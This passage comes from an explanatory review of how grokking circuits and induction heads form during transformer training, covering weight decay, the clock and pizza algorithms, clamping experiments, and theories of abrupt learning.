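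The critical size marks a phase transition in the strict sense. It can be used to predict which circuit should dominate after enough training, but not the step at which validation accuracy will jump.

### How much depends on weight decay?

Without weight decay, excluded loss in the modular-addition network did not rise, which suggests that the general circuit never formed and that weight decay matters for more than the cleanup. Stronger decay made grokking faster. (Nanda and colleagues give about 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for 3.0, but these figures look swapped, since they contradict both their conclusion and the plot caption.) Moderate rates of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, also led to grokking.

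Weight decay seems to need to continue throughout training. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) compares constant decay with decay applied for only part of training, in a two-layer transformer that adds modulo 67. The network grokked at about step 700 with constant decay and at about step 3,500 with the time-limited schedule. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also finds that weight decay is the dominant factor, but only within a limited range. In five network configurations, grokking occurred at a similar average weight size, and changing the activation function mainly altered how quickly the network reached that size.

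Explanations differ on what the strength of weight decay determines. Networks trained on addition modulo 53 generalised with a decay of 5 but never with a decay of 1. Nanda and colleagues suspect that memorising so small a table incurs little penalty from weight decay, so only strong decay favours the general solution. According to Varma and colleagues' theory, the strength should affect how long the network takes to switch circuits, but not which circuit is more efficient. The two views are compatible if the runs with weaker decay were too short.

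A larger set of runs has the same ambiguity. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 210 small transformers to add modulo 97 and estimated a weight decay threshold of 0.0158, below which few networks grokked. (Verma is an independent researcher, not the Varma of circuit efficiency.) Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to grok from 1,090 to 83 epochs. At a decay of 10, all heads collapsed to the same pattern and the networks failed to grok. But because training ran for a fixed number of epochs, the threshold may partly reflect when training stopped. A different protocol, which pooled four arithmetic operations, gave an estimate of 0.0077 for networks of the same size.

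*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) most directly challenges the idea that grokking needs weight decay. It reports that networks with attention fixed at one-third for each of the three tokens reached 100 per cent validation accuracy in all ten random initialisations, without the long plateau. A variant without weight decay did equally well, but it constrains the network's geometry to a sphere, which may partly substitute for weight decay. The million-step run of Power and colleagues, which also had no weight decay, is perhaps cleaner evidence that grokking can happen without it.

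The three phases are also open to dispute. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, in which weight decay prunes noise and refines already-learned features into a sparse set of frequencies. On this account, part of the final circuit forms during memorisation, and circuit formation and cleanup are less distinct. The circuit does not first appear at the jump in validation accuracy on either account.

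### The clock and the pizza

Restricted loss shows that a network has come to use certain frequencies, but different circuits can use the same ones. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer networks that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, whose heads could not change their patterns during training. Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles, but they used these circles to add in different ways.

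The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which the researchers call the clock. The network with constant attention averaged the two embeddings instead. The average of two points on a circle is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

Its direction depends on the sum, up to a reversal, and its length depends on the difference between a and b. The network can work out which slice of the circle's interior the point lies in, hence the name pizza. The two algorithms give different scores:

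clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm works poorly when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and its direction gives little information about the sum. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with just one of its circles, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, which fail on different pairs, it got 91.4 per cent right. The clock network got 100 per cent right with three.

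The researchers told the algorithms apart by checking how much the score for the right answer depends on a − b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0 to 1, and was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. They also found sharp switches between the algorithms as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention.

These comparisons show that we can't tell from high accuracy on this task which circuit a network has learned, or whether its heads ever changed. They cover only trained networks, so they don't establish that the two accuracy curves look alike. Restricted loss wouldn't be enough to tell the circuits apart either. It keeps only the part of the scores that depends on a + b, and the extra factor in the pizza formula averages about 0.64, so a growing pizza circuit would lower restricted loss in much the same way as a growing clock circuit.

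### Following the heads through grokking

Nanda and colleagues show attention patterns only for trained networks, so we don't know when the four heads became periodic. They may have changed gradually during circuit formation or quickly at some point within it.

Verma comes closer by recording attention throughout training. The main networks have four layers with eight heads each, and Verma measures, among other things, the average cosine similarity between the attention patterns of heads in the same layer. In 50 runs with a weight decay of 1, the heads became more alike around epochs 100 to 200, close to when the networks grokked. In the trajectory Verma describes, similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995. Between epochs 1,000 and 3,000, the heads grew apart again, to about 0.88, while validation accuracy stayed near its plateau.

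The heads thus differentiated most visibly after the jump. Verma also reset two of the eight heads at the point in training when the heads differed most in how widely they spread their attention. This reduced the later differences between heads but left final accuracy unchanged. The differences may not be needed for the task, or the other six heads may have compensated for the two that were reset.

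Similarity between heads can rule out some patterns, though it can't identify the one they share. By a rough calculation, a layer whose heads had the periodic patterns of the modular-addition network would have a similarity of about 0.92. Even one such layer would lower the average over four layers to 0.98 or less, so at an average of 0.995 the heads were probably too alike to be multiplying at different frequencies. They may have been averaging the operands, as a pizza network does.

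*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) swaps activations between inputs in a 48-layer transformer to measure how heads affect the answer rather than where they attend. It reports that many heads in the middle layers affect the answer less as training continues. Its checkpoints, at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, are too far apart to show whether the heads or accuracy changed first.

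None of these studies tracks the heads' single-frequency patterns through grokking and compares them with the circuit's growth. Researchers could do this fairly easily by fitting the formula for the attention weight A to each head at every checkpoint, then plotting the share of variation it explains next to excluded loss and validation accuracy. They would also have to ablate the heads at those checkpoints, because two of the four have periodic patterns that cancel out.

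## Does the formation of induction heads cause the jump?

Induction heads tend to appear just as the model improves, and they can develop without a memorisation phase, unlike the circuits in grokking, which form while the model still relies on memorised answers. To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, researchers have altered the architecture, the data and the heads' activations during training.

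### Two heads working in sequence

Suppose a transformer reads "red 7 blue 4 red" and has to continue the pattern with 7. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from 7 to the first "red" and copies information about it into the vector at 7, which then represents both the 7 and the fact that "red" came before it. The same head adds information about "blue" to the vector at 4.

In the second layer, the induction head at the final "red" produces a query for positions that follow an earlier "red". It computes its keys from the first head's output, so the query best matches the key at the position of 7. The induction head attends there, and its OV circuit copies the 7 to the output.

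A single layer can't do this, because its score for the position of 7 would depend only on the vectors for 7 and the final "red", and neither vector contains the information that 7 came after "red". In the two-layer circuit, each head also depends on the other. The second head can't distinguish 7 from 4 without the information that the first one copies, and that information has no effect on the answer without the second head.

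### Evidence from language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) gave the first evidence that induction heads matter for a jump. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 language models through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference measures in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to improve later predictions.

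In models with at least two layers, the difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.) Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never formed induction heads or gained much in-context learning.

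The models' mistakes changed too. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before it is followed by "Potter". After the jump, a model was better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter". We would expect this error from a head that copies whatever followed the same word last time.

The 34 models are not independent tests, because models with the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, though they repeated the small runs on a different dataset and found the same pattern. For the larger models, they saved a snapshot only when the number of steps had doubled, so only about one snapshot falls in the window when the induction heads form and the jump occurs. That is too few to show which change came first.

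To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They mixed each position's key with the key of the position before it:

new key at j = s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_(j−1)

The model learns a separate s, between 0 and 1, for each head. In the example, the key at 7 can now include "red" without a previous-token head. If in-context learning depends on induction heads, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner, and both happened.

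This shows that access to the preceding token affects when in-context learning appears. It is weaker evidence about induction heads in particular, because any other mechanism that needs the preceding token would also benefit. Olsson and colleagues raise a similar worry about large models, where several kinds of heads that work across layers might form at the same time and all contribute to the jump.

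They also removed heads from small models at checkpoints throughout training. In models without MLPs, the induction heads produced almost all in-context learning from the start of the jump to the end of training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a comparable test on larger, fully trained models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

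Like other ablations of trained models, these tests don't show why the heads appear suddenly, or whether the jump would have happened differently if part of the circuit had been present from the start.

### Many heads for one task

Singh and colleagues addressed those questions with their two-layer network, which is given two labelled images and has to label a third. They used 50 classes of images and 5 labels, and assigned the labels at random in every sequence. Images therefore have no fixed labels to memorise, so the network has to use the two examples.

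A standard run uses about a million training sequences, but only 78,400 different sequences are possible, so some repeat and the training is not strictly online. Even so, the network doesn't go through a memorisation phase. Its accuracy rises from the plateau near 50 per cent to 99.99 per cent, and at that point it also does well on new classes and new pairs of labels.

Induction heads form during the rise, but the finished network can do almost as well with any one of them removed. Singh and colleagues also trained the network from the same initial weights with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. With any one of the eight, the network learned the task almost perfectly, but later than with all of them. The extra heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it.

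The head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to emerge in the full network, where it became the strongest. The evidence is mixed on whether the later heads specialised in what it got wrong. On its own, the strongest head got 1,553 of the training sequences wrong, and the other heads generally did worse than usual on those sequences. But two of the later heads were good at copying the labels that the strongest head copied least reliably.

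The first layer is also redundant. Three of its heads attend to the previous token, and each can support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The other five matter for copying. When Singh and colleagues removed these five while keeping the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy fell to 34 per cent. When they did the same to the three previous-token heads, accuracy stayed at 99.85 per cent. The working circuit is therefore larger than the two-head sketch, and the network has to learn to copy a label as well as find it.

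### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

To find out which parts cause the jump, Singh and colleagues used clamping. They fixed some of the network's activations at ideal values from the first step of training and let the network learn the rest. They divide the circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information into the current position.
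3. The second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

Giving the network a trained first layer would be simpler, but the second layer would still have to learn where the first layer writes its information. When Singh and colleagues tried this with first layers from different runs, the network learned much faster with the layer from its own initialisation than with the others, even though all of them contained working previous-token heads. The same problem may affect other experiments that transplant weights, such as the matrix completion experiment. Clamping activations largely avoids it.

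For the main clamping experiments, they kept only the strongest second-layer head, the simplest version of the network that still showed a jump:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop |
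| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues report that the change lasted about 200,000 iterations when they supplied nothing and 75,000 when they supplied the first-layer operation. The iterations are presumably sequences rather than updates, because a run of a million sequences in batches of 32 has only about 31,000 updates.

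The jump still occurs when the previous-token pattern is perfect, even though researchers often use that pattern to track the formation of an induction circuit. Clamping every first-layer head to this pattern severely slowed learning, perhaps because no head was then free to help with copying.

Clamping the whole first-layer operation helped more, but the jump remained. The remaining parts together must therefore have caused a jump. In one way, this clamp made the task easier than a real first layer would, because it kept the copied information separate from the original token instead of adding the two together. Changing the keys, as Olsson and colleagues did, resembles this clamp because it also gives the network the preceding token's information in a usable form. Both changes made the improvement come earlier without providing the whole circuit.

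From these experiments, Singh and colleagues identify three subcircuits: attending to the previous token and copying it, matching, and copying the label. Label copying was the surprise, because researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and finding the right token was difficult.

### Does the attention have to be perfect?

Early in normal training, no head has the perfect attention that clamping can impose. Singh and colleagues therefore also fixed the attention of one second-layer head at intermediate levels and let the other heads learn. At one level, the head gave 0.7 of its attention to the correct label and 0.3 to the wrong one.

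With perfect attention, the loss declined smoothly. Less accurate attention slowed the decline, and when the head attended equally to both labels, the usual plateau and jump returned. This graded response is good evidence that the quality of the match affects the shape of the loss curve.

The loss also declined smoothly when a head attended only to the wrong label, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. So a head can remove the jump on this task without being an induction head, as long as it distinguishes the two labels in a way that the rest of the network can use. The network did less well on new pairs of labels when this head was slightly imperfect, which may be why such heads don't normally develop when there are more than two labels to choose from.

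Clamping also shows that a component can improve abruptly in normal training because it depends on another component, even if learning it is not inherently abrupt. Checkpoints from a normal run can hide this. Singh and colleagues took such checkpoints, gave each one perfect attention to the correct label, and measured how well it copied. By this measure, copying also appeared to develop suddenly. But when the network had perfect attention throughout training, its copying improved smoothly.

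### Which part delays the jump?

The same method explains why some versions of the task take longer to learn. Singh and colleagues found that increasing either the number of image classes or the number of labels usually delayed the jump. The ordinary loss curve couldn't show whether the two delays had the same cause.

They then clamped two of the subcircuits and trained only the third. More classes slowed only the learning of matching, while more labels made only copying much slower to learn. This makes sense, since the network has to distinguish more images when there are more classes and reproduce more labels when there are more labels. When they supplied only the first-layer operation and trained matching and copying together, both changes caused delays.

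The main clamping results held in five random initialisations. The effect of the number of labels was slightly less consistent, because models sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might also delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

### Three factors that multiply

Why do parts that learn smoothly alone produce a jump together? Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which training has to learn three vectors whose product matches a target. A version with three ordinary numbers is easier to calculate:

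loss = (1 − abc)² / 2

One can think of a, b and c as the strengths of the three subcircuits. Under gradient flow, which is training in infinitely small steps, a changes at the rate

da/dt = (1 − abc) · bc

and the formulas for b and c have the same form. If all three start at 0.01, then bc is only 0.0001, so a hardly grows. The same is true of b and c. Clamping a factor means setting it to 1 from the start:

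| Factors left to learn | Initial growth rate of each | Time until the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0001 | About 99 |
| Two | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One | 0.99 | 0.7 |

With three factors, the product takes about 98 time units to reach 0.1, then 2 more to reach 0.9. The climb from 0.1 to 0.9 also takes about 2 units with one or two factors, so in this example the extra factors lengthen the plateau without making the climb steeper. With only one factor to learn, there is no plateau, and the factor approaches 1 exponentially.

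The plateau occurs because the point where all three factors are zero is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, although some directions lead to a lower loss. Moving all three factors from 0 to a small value ε lowers the loss by about ε³, compared with ε² for two factors, so the slope is much gentler with three. If the factors started at 0.001 instead of 0.01, reaching 0.5 would take about 999 time units with three factors and 6.9 with two.

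These times depend heavily on the starting values, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how long a transformer will take. The example shows why it can be misleading to single out one component as the cause. All three factors rise together as the loss falls, and clamping any one of them shortens the wait by the same amount.

### The parts may not develop together

The subcircuits of a transformer aren't interchangeable like a, b and c. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer that reads item-label pairs and must then label one of the items again. They prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe the weights throughout training if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction.

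In Muşat and colleagues' experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third sends that label to the output. When only these three were allowed to change, the loss fell in almost the same way, though slightly sooner, so the other 16 weren't needed for the circuit to develop.

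The proof of the order in which the three parts form also assumes, among other things, that the final item always belongs to the last pair. A part counts as formed when its number reaches 0.5. With N pairs in the context, the output part forms first, in a time that grows in proportion to N. Matching forms next and attention to the previous token last, each in a time that grows in proportion to N². With long contexts, doubling the number of pairs would make the complete circuit take about four times as long to form.

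The output part can develop early because even an untrained attention layer returns an average of the items and labels, and this average includes the right label. Matching develops before attention to the previous token, although an induction head needs both. This is possible because an untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over the current token and everything before it. The first label gives half its attention to its own item, the second label gives that item a quarter, the third a sixth, and so on. Each item therefore has more weight at its own label than at any other label, which is enough for a rough match to develop. Once the match has formed, the first layer gets a strong signal to attend to the previous token.

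This may partly explain why a perfect previous-token pattern made so little difference in Singh and colleagues' experiments. With only two pairs in each sequence, an untrained first layer already passes on a fairly strong trace of each image. The result also means that the circuit's most recognisable attention pattern could be the last part to form, after a rough version of the circuit has begun to work.

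### What changes before the jump

A network may also improve gradually before the jump by using a simpler strategy. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by an MLP. Each sequence contained eight items with labels from a set of 32, then a final item for the network to label. On sequences with unfamiliar items, accuracy first rose slowly, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

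During the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the labels in the context without knowing which was right. This raises the expected accuracy from 1 in 32, about 3 per cent, to 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent. Reddy used four progress measures to track the change:

- how much each token attends to the previous token in the first layer
- how much the final item attends to the correct label in the second layer
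- how often the network answers with any label from the context
- how much the final item attends to all the labels in the context together

The last two rose during the slow phase, and the first two, which describe the induction circuit, rose at the jump. Reddy aligned six runs at the point where accuracy crossed 50 per cent, and their curves were very similar. So the second-layer head began to change before the jump, but the part of its pattern that identifies the right label appeared only at the jump.

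To test whether the early change in attention was necessary, Reddy built a smaller model in which three parameters control the attention. One of them lets the final item attend more to labels than to items. When Reddy fixed this parameter at zero, the jump still occurred. The head's early preference for labels, seen in the full network, therefore appears unnecessary for the induction circuit to form, at least in the smaller model.

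Learning to answer with labels from the context did seem to help. Reddy removed the benefit of this strategy by using only eight labels and including all of them in every sequence. Only two of six runs then learned the task, while the other four improved slowly and settled on a poor solution. The results of Singh and colleagues suggest that having fewer labels makes copying easier, so the failures probably came from losing the simpler strategy.

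Reddy explains this with a simplified formula for how the parts interact. If p is the strength of attention to the previous token, m the strength of the match, and N the number of pairs, then

y = m · e^p / (e^p + N)

attention to the correct label = e^y / (e^y + 2N)

With eight pairs, attention to the correct label reaches one half when y is about 2.8. This requires m to be about 25 if p is zero, but only 2.8 if the previous-token head works perfectly. Improving the first layer can therefore make the same match up to nine times as effective, so the two parts can improve together very quickly.

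The output layer adds a third stage, because finding the right label helps only if the network can turn it into an answer. The simpler strategy trains the output layer first. In Reddy's simulation of this formula, the output strength grew slowly until the other two parameters suddenly began to increase. Muşat and colleagues also found that the output part develops first, and they say their three parameters correspond to Reddy's.

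The same network can also memorise the labels of familiar items. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) later studied the sharp switch from memorisation to in-context learning as the variety of training tasks increases. This switch is a change in which solution different runs reach, so it is closer to a strict phase transition than a jump within one run is.

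### When a simpler solution gets in the way

The simpler strategy in Reddy's task seems to help the induction circuit form, but in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found a case where a simpler strategy probably hinders it. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Each sequence came from a new chain with two or three possible tokens, so training was online and the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

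Take the sequence 1 2 1 2 1 1 2 1 2. A network that ignores the sequence gives the next token a probability of 0.5 of being 1. A network that counts single tokens finds five 1s and four 2s, which suggests about 0.56. The best strategy is to look only at what followed each earlier 2, which was a 1 all three times. With equal prior weight on all possible probabilities, the estimate is

(number of times 1 followed 2 + 1) / (number of times any token followed 2 + 2) = 4/5

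or 0.8. An induction head can supply these counts by attending to every token that followed an earlier 2. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head.

The transformers went through the three strategies in order. The loss dropped quickly, stayed for a long time near the level expected from counting single tokens, and then dropped again to near the best possible level. In the attention maps for one example sequence, attention was uniform at first. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The loss of a one-layer transformer never dropped a second time.

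On a related task, in which each token depends on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages. Transformers with one head per layer never did better than the strategy that uses only the previous token.

Shortly before the second drop on the original task, the first-layer head began to favour tokens an odd number of places back, even though only the immediately preceding token is useful. Edelman and colleagues had predicted this from a simplified model. In that model, the first training step moves the second layer towards the right match but mainly pushes the first layer to attend to the current token. Attention to the previous token becomes dominant only at the second step, when attention to tokens at other odd distances also grows. This order resembles the one that Muşat and colleagues proved, although Edelman and colleagues say the evidence from actual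 transformers is less clear.

To find out whether counting single tokens helps or delays the final solution, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which those counts carry no information. The networks learned much faster and spent little time on the plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. So a network probably doesn't have to learn the simpler counting solution first.

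Reddy's network often failed to learn without its simpler strategy, while the network of Edelman and colleagues learned faster without its own. One likely reason is that Reddy's simpler strategy, choosing any label from the context, trains an output layer that the induction circuit can use later. The simpler strategy in the other network, counting single tokens, encourages the first layer to attend to the current token, and the network has to reverse this before it can attend to the previous one. Both experiments changed the training data rather than the heads, so other effects of those changes could explain the results.

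## Why is the change abrupt, and can it be predicted?

When a circuit has several parts that depend on one another, as in the example of three multiplied factors, each part learns slowly until the others have improved. This can explain a plateau within one training run. It doesn't establish whether a head needs a critical amount of data to form, or whether measurements before the jump could predict it. Recent theories of attention address both questions, and in one theory, the answers differ for softmax and linear attention.

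### Two competing attention patterns

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with one layer and one attention head that has to learn a previous-token head, the first half of an induction head. Each input is a sequence of L random tokens from a vocabulary of V. At each position, the network has to output the token just before it, except at the first position, where it has to output the last token in the sequence.

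Lavie and colleagues describe the head's attention as a mixture of two patterns. In uniform attention, every position gets a weight of 1/L, so the head's output depends only on how often each token occurs in the sequence. In copy attention, all the weight goes to the previous token.

attention = c₁ · (uniform attention) + (c_G / √L) · (copy attention)

The numbers c₁ and c_G are order parameters, a physics term for quantities that distinguish one phase of a system from another. For example, the magnetisation of iron is zero above a critical temperature and non-zero below it.

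With softmax, the attention weights sum to 1, so c₁ + c_G/√L = 1 and only one of the two numbers is free. If L is 25 and c_G is 2.5, half of the attention is uniform and the other half goes to the previous token, which ends up with a weight of 0.52. With linear attention, both numbers can vary freely, and the head contributes nothing if both are zero.

The theory is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that small weights are more probable than large ones, and calculates how probable each attention pattern becomes given the training data:

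probability of a pattern ∝ exp(−Λs)

Here s is the height of an effective landscape over the order parameters. It is low for patterns that fit the data and need only small weights, and it also accounts for how many settings of the weights produce the same pattern. The scale factor Λ grows with L and was 750 in the experiments, so a difference of 0.01 in s makes the pattern with the lower s about 1,800 times as probable. The network should therefore almost always end up at the lowest point of the landscape.

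Adding training data makes fitting the data more important relative to keeping the weights small. This changes the shape of the landscape and can move its lowest point.

### A jump with softmax, a gradual shift with linear attention

With softmax, the landscape can have two minima, one with weak copying and one with strong copying. As the training set grows, the strong-copying minimum deepens. When it becomes the deeper of the two, the lowest point jumps from weak to strong copying, which is a first-order phase transition. Lavie and colleagues place this transition at about 300 training sequences for L = 25 and V = 5, and the loss drops abruptly there.

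The jump may leave the copy head only partly formed. In a rough calculation from their formula, with the strengths of the weight priors set to 1, the jump comes at about 277 sequences. The attention weight on the previous token jumps from about 6 to 19 per cent, and reaches only about 37 per cent with 800 sequences. This fits the attention patterns Lavie and colleagues describe, in which copying begins to appear at 300 sequences and is sharper at 800.

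With linear attention and very little data, the lowest point is where both order parameters are zero, so the network ignores the context. Beyond a critical amount of data, c₁ starts to grow from zero without a jump. This is a second-order phase transition. Near such a transition, the landscape for an order parameter m has roughly the form

s(m) = (r/2) m² + (u/4) m⁴

where u is positive and r falls as the amount of data grows. While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. Once r is negative, it lies at m = ±√(−r/u). With u = 1, an r of −0.01 gives an m of 0.1, and an r of −0.04 gives 0.2. The order parameter thus rises steeply but continuously.

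After this transition, the linear head attends uniformly. With a few hundred more sequences, its attention shifts gradually towards copying. Lavie and colleagues call this shift a crossover, a rapid but smooth change. The uniform component already pulls the copy component slightly away from zero, so copying grows without a second phase transition.

Softmax heads do not go through the first of these changes. Their attention is already uniform when all their scores are small, so they have no phase in which they ignore the context.

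The paper gives conflicting figures for how many training sequences it takes for the linear head to start attending uniformly. The formula gives about 23, and an appendix has the attention pattern departing from zero at about 20, but the section on experiments gives about 100. The lower figures are more likely to be right, since the paper also describes the pattern at 100 sequences as occurring after the transition. The experiments can't locate the transition precisely, because Lavie and colleagues trained networks on 20, 60 and 100 sequences but nothing in between.

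Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each size, first with the Adam optimiser and then with a noisy method that samples from the probability distribution in the theory. Both sets of results matched the predictions closely. With linear attention, some Adam runs stopped at a higher loss, and the researchers excluded them because the theory describes only the lowest point of the loss. All the softmax runs reached it.

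A first-order transition involves two minima, but by the same rough calculation, both exist only between about 270 and 295 sequences. Only one of the sizes tested, 275, lies in that range, which may be why no softmax run got stuck.

### How much data the head needs

The theory predicts how the critical amount of data grows with the length of the sequences and the size of the vocabulary:

uniform attention, linear head: on the order of V²

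copying, linear head: on the order of L^(3/2) V^(1/2)

copying, softmax head: on the order of L ln² L

The ln² L comes from the softmax. To give the previous token about half of its attention, a head must score that token about ln L higher than the others. The penalty on weights grows with the square of the score, so the benefit of fitting the data must outweigh a penalty proportional to ln² L.

Lavie and colleagues say that softmax reduces the data needed for copying by a factor on the order of √(LV). This leaves out the logarithm, which matters a great deal at ordinary lengths. The following values come from their full formulas, with V = 5, the same noise per position as in the experiments and the prior strengths again set to 1:

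| Sequence length | Uniform attention, linear | Copying, linear | Copying, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 322 | 252 |
| 100 | 28 | 2,660 | 1,850 |
| 400 | 29 | 21,400 | 11,900 |

With 400 tokens, √(LV) is about 45, but the linear head needs only 1.8 times as much data as the softmax head. (The softmax formula is an approximation for long sequences, which helps explain why it gives 252 sequences at a length of 25 when the observed jump is at about 300.)

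Each point in these results describes a separate network after training, and the networks differ in how many sequences they were trained on. The theory therefore predicts that a softmax network trained on 400 sequences will learn to copy and one trained on 200 will not, but it doesn't predict the step at which the first network's attention changes. Even in online training, where the amount of data grows with every step, training for more steps is not equivalent to training a separate network on more sequences, because a network partway through an online run has seen each example once and has not settled into the best pattern for the data so far.

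The theory also depends on several simplifications:

- The network has one layer and one head, with no MLP, and each position can also see later tokens.
- The tokens are independent and equally common, unlike words in a text.
- The network gets the previous token as an explicit target, instead of learning to copy because copying helps it predict the next token.
- The vectors inside the network are extremely long (10,000 numbers in the experiments), and the sequences are long too.
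- The penalty on weights is strong enough that the network performs about equally well on training and new data.
- The head's attention is a mixture of the uniform and copy patterns. This held almost exactly for softmax in the experiments, and less well for linear heads sampled with the noisy method near the crossover.

The sharp transition itself exists only in the limit of an infinitely large system. In a finite network it is slightly smoothed.

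It is also unclear how far the theory explains the abrupt formation of a whole induction circuit. Singh and colleagues gave their network perfect attention to the previous token from the start, and the loss still plateaued and then dropped. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is to study a two-layer network, where the character of the transition might change.

### Why concentrating on a few tokens takes time

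*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) instead explains the abruptness through training time. In sparse attention, a head gives most of its weight to a few tokens. Before training, a head that reads T tokens gives each about 1/T of its attention, so one relevant token barely affects the output. The network therefore gets only a weak signal for learning to attend to that token or to use it.

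They built a small model to show this. Its input is a sequence of T random vectors of d numbers each, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model takes a softmax-weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by a weight matrix. It learns one attention score for each position, and that score doesn't depend on the vector there.

Under mild assumptions, two numbers are enough to describe training. One is w, which measures how far the weight matrix has moved towards the right function. The other is a, the attention score of the last vector minus that of any other vector. Both start at zero, and at first they grow at the rates

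dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt = w / (T√d)

Attention does not start changing until the weights have started to change, because da/dt is zero when w is zero. Solving the equations gives w = sinh(t/(T√d)) and a = cosh(t/(T√d)) − 1. When w reaches 0.1, a is only 0.005, but when w reaches 1.2, a is about 0.56. By then each makes the other grow faster, and the loss soon drops sharply.

This resembles the three-factor example, but here the plateau comes from how many tokens compete for attention. The time to escape it is approximately

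(T√d / 2) · ln(ε T√d)

where ε is the fraction by which the loss has to fall. For d = 64 and ε = 0.8, increasing the sequence length from 256 to 512 raises the escape time from about 7,600 to 16,600 units, slightly more than double. Simulations of the model closely matched this growth.

The order in which the parts learn agrees with Han and Ghoshdastidar's result, in which the output layer had to favour the target symbol before attention could move towards it. In Zucchet and colleagues' model, however, attention is still the bottleneck in the sense that longer sequences dilute it and so prolong the plateau.

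### Repetition shortens the wait

If the dilution of attention causes the delay, making the relevant token more common should shorten it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by repeating the relevant vector B times in each sequence, always in the same positions. A head with uniform attention then gives B/T of its attention to the relevant vector. The plateau became almost exactly B times shorter.

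They also repeated a vector across training examples. With probability p, the relevant vector was the same special vector each time. The model learned how to treat this vector first, which led it to attend to the relevant position, and the improved attention then helped it learn everything else. The predicted plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, a p of 0.2 shortens the plateau by 44 per cent and a p of 0.5 shortens it by 75 per cent. The plateau is also shorter on test data with no repetition. In the long run, though, a model trained with repetition learns more slowly, because its training data contains less information about other vectors.

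In a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, the plateau also grew with d and T, but roughly as d^1.29 · T^0.80 rather than d^0.5 · T. The exponents changed again when Zucchet and colleagues changed the optimiser, the architecture or the task. A researcher who has measured the plateau in several easy versions of a task could therefore estimate it for a harder version, but would need new measurements for a different type of network.

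They then trained transformers on a task that requires an induction head. The context contains pairs of tokens, and the network has to recall the partner of one token. The time to reach 5 per cent accuracy grew as

(size of vocabulary)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

so doubling the number of pairs made the wait almost five times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent is high because two attention layers have to learn sparse patterns together, with each adding about one to it. They didn't test this directly.

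Repetition shortened the wait here too, by up to a factor of four when it occurred within contexts and up to a factor of two when it occurred across examples. But with too much repetition, the network learned a shortcut. If the token in question appears several times in the context, its partner does too, so the network can answer with the most frequent partner. Accuracy on contexts without repetition then stayed low and in some cases rose only late in training, much as in grokking.

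### One pattern after another

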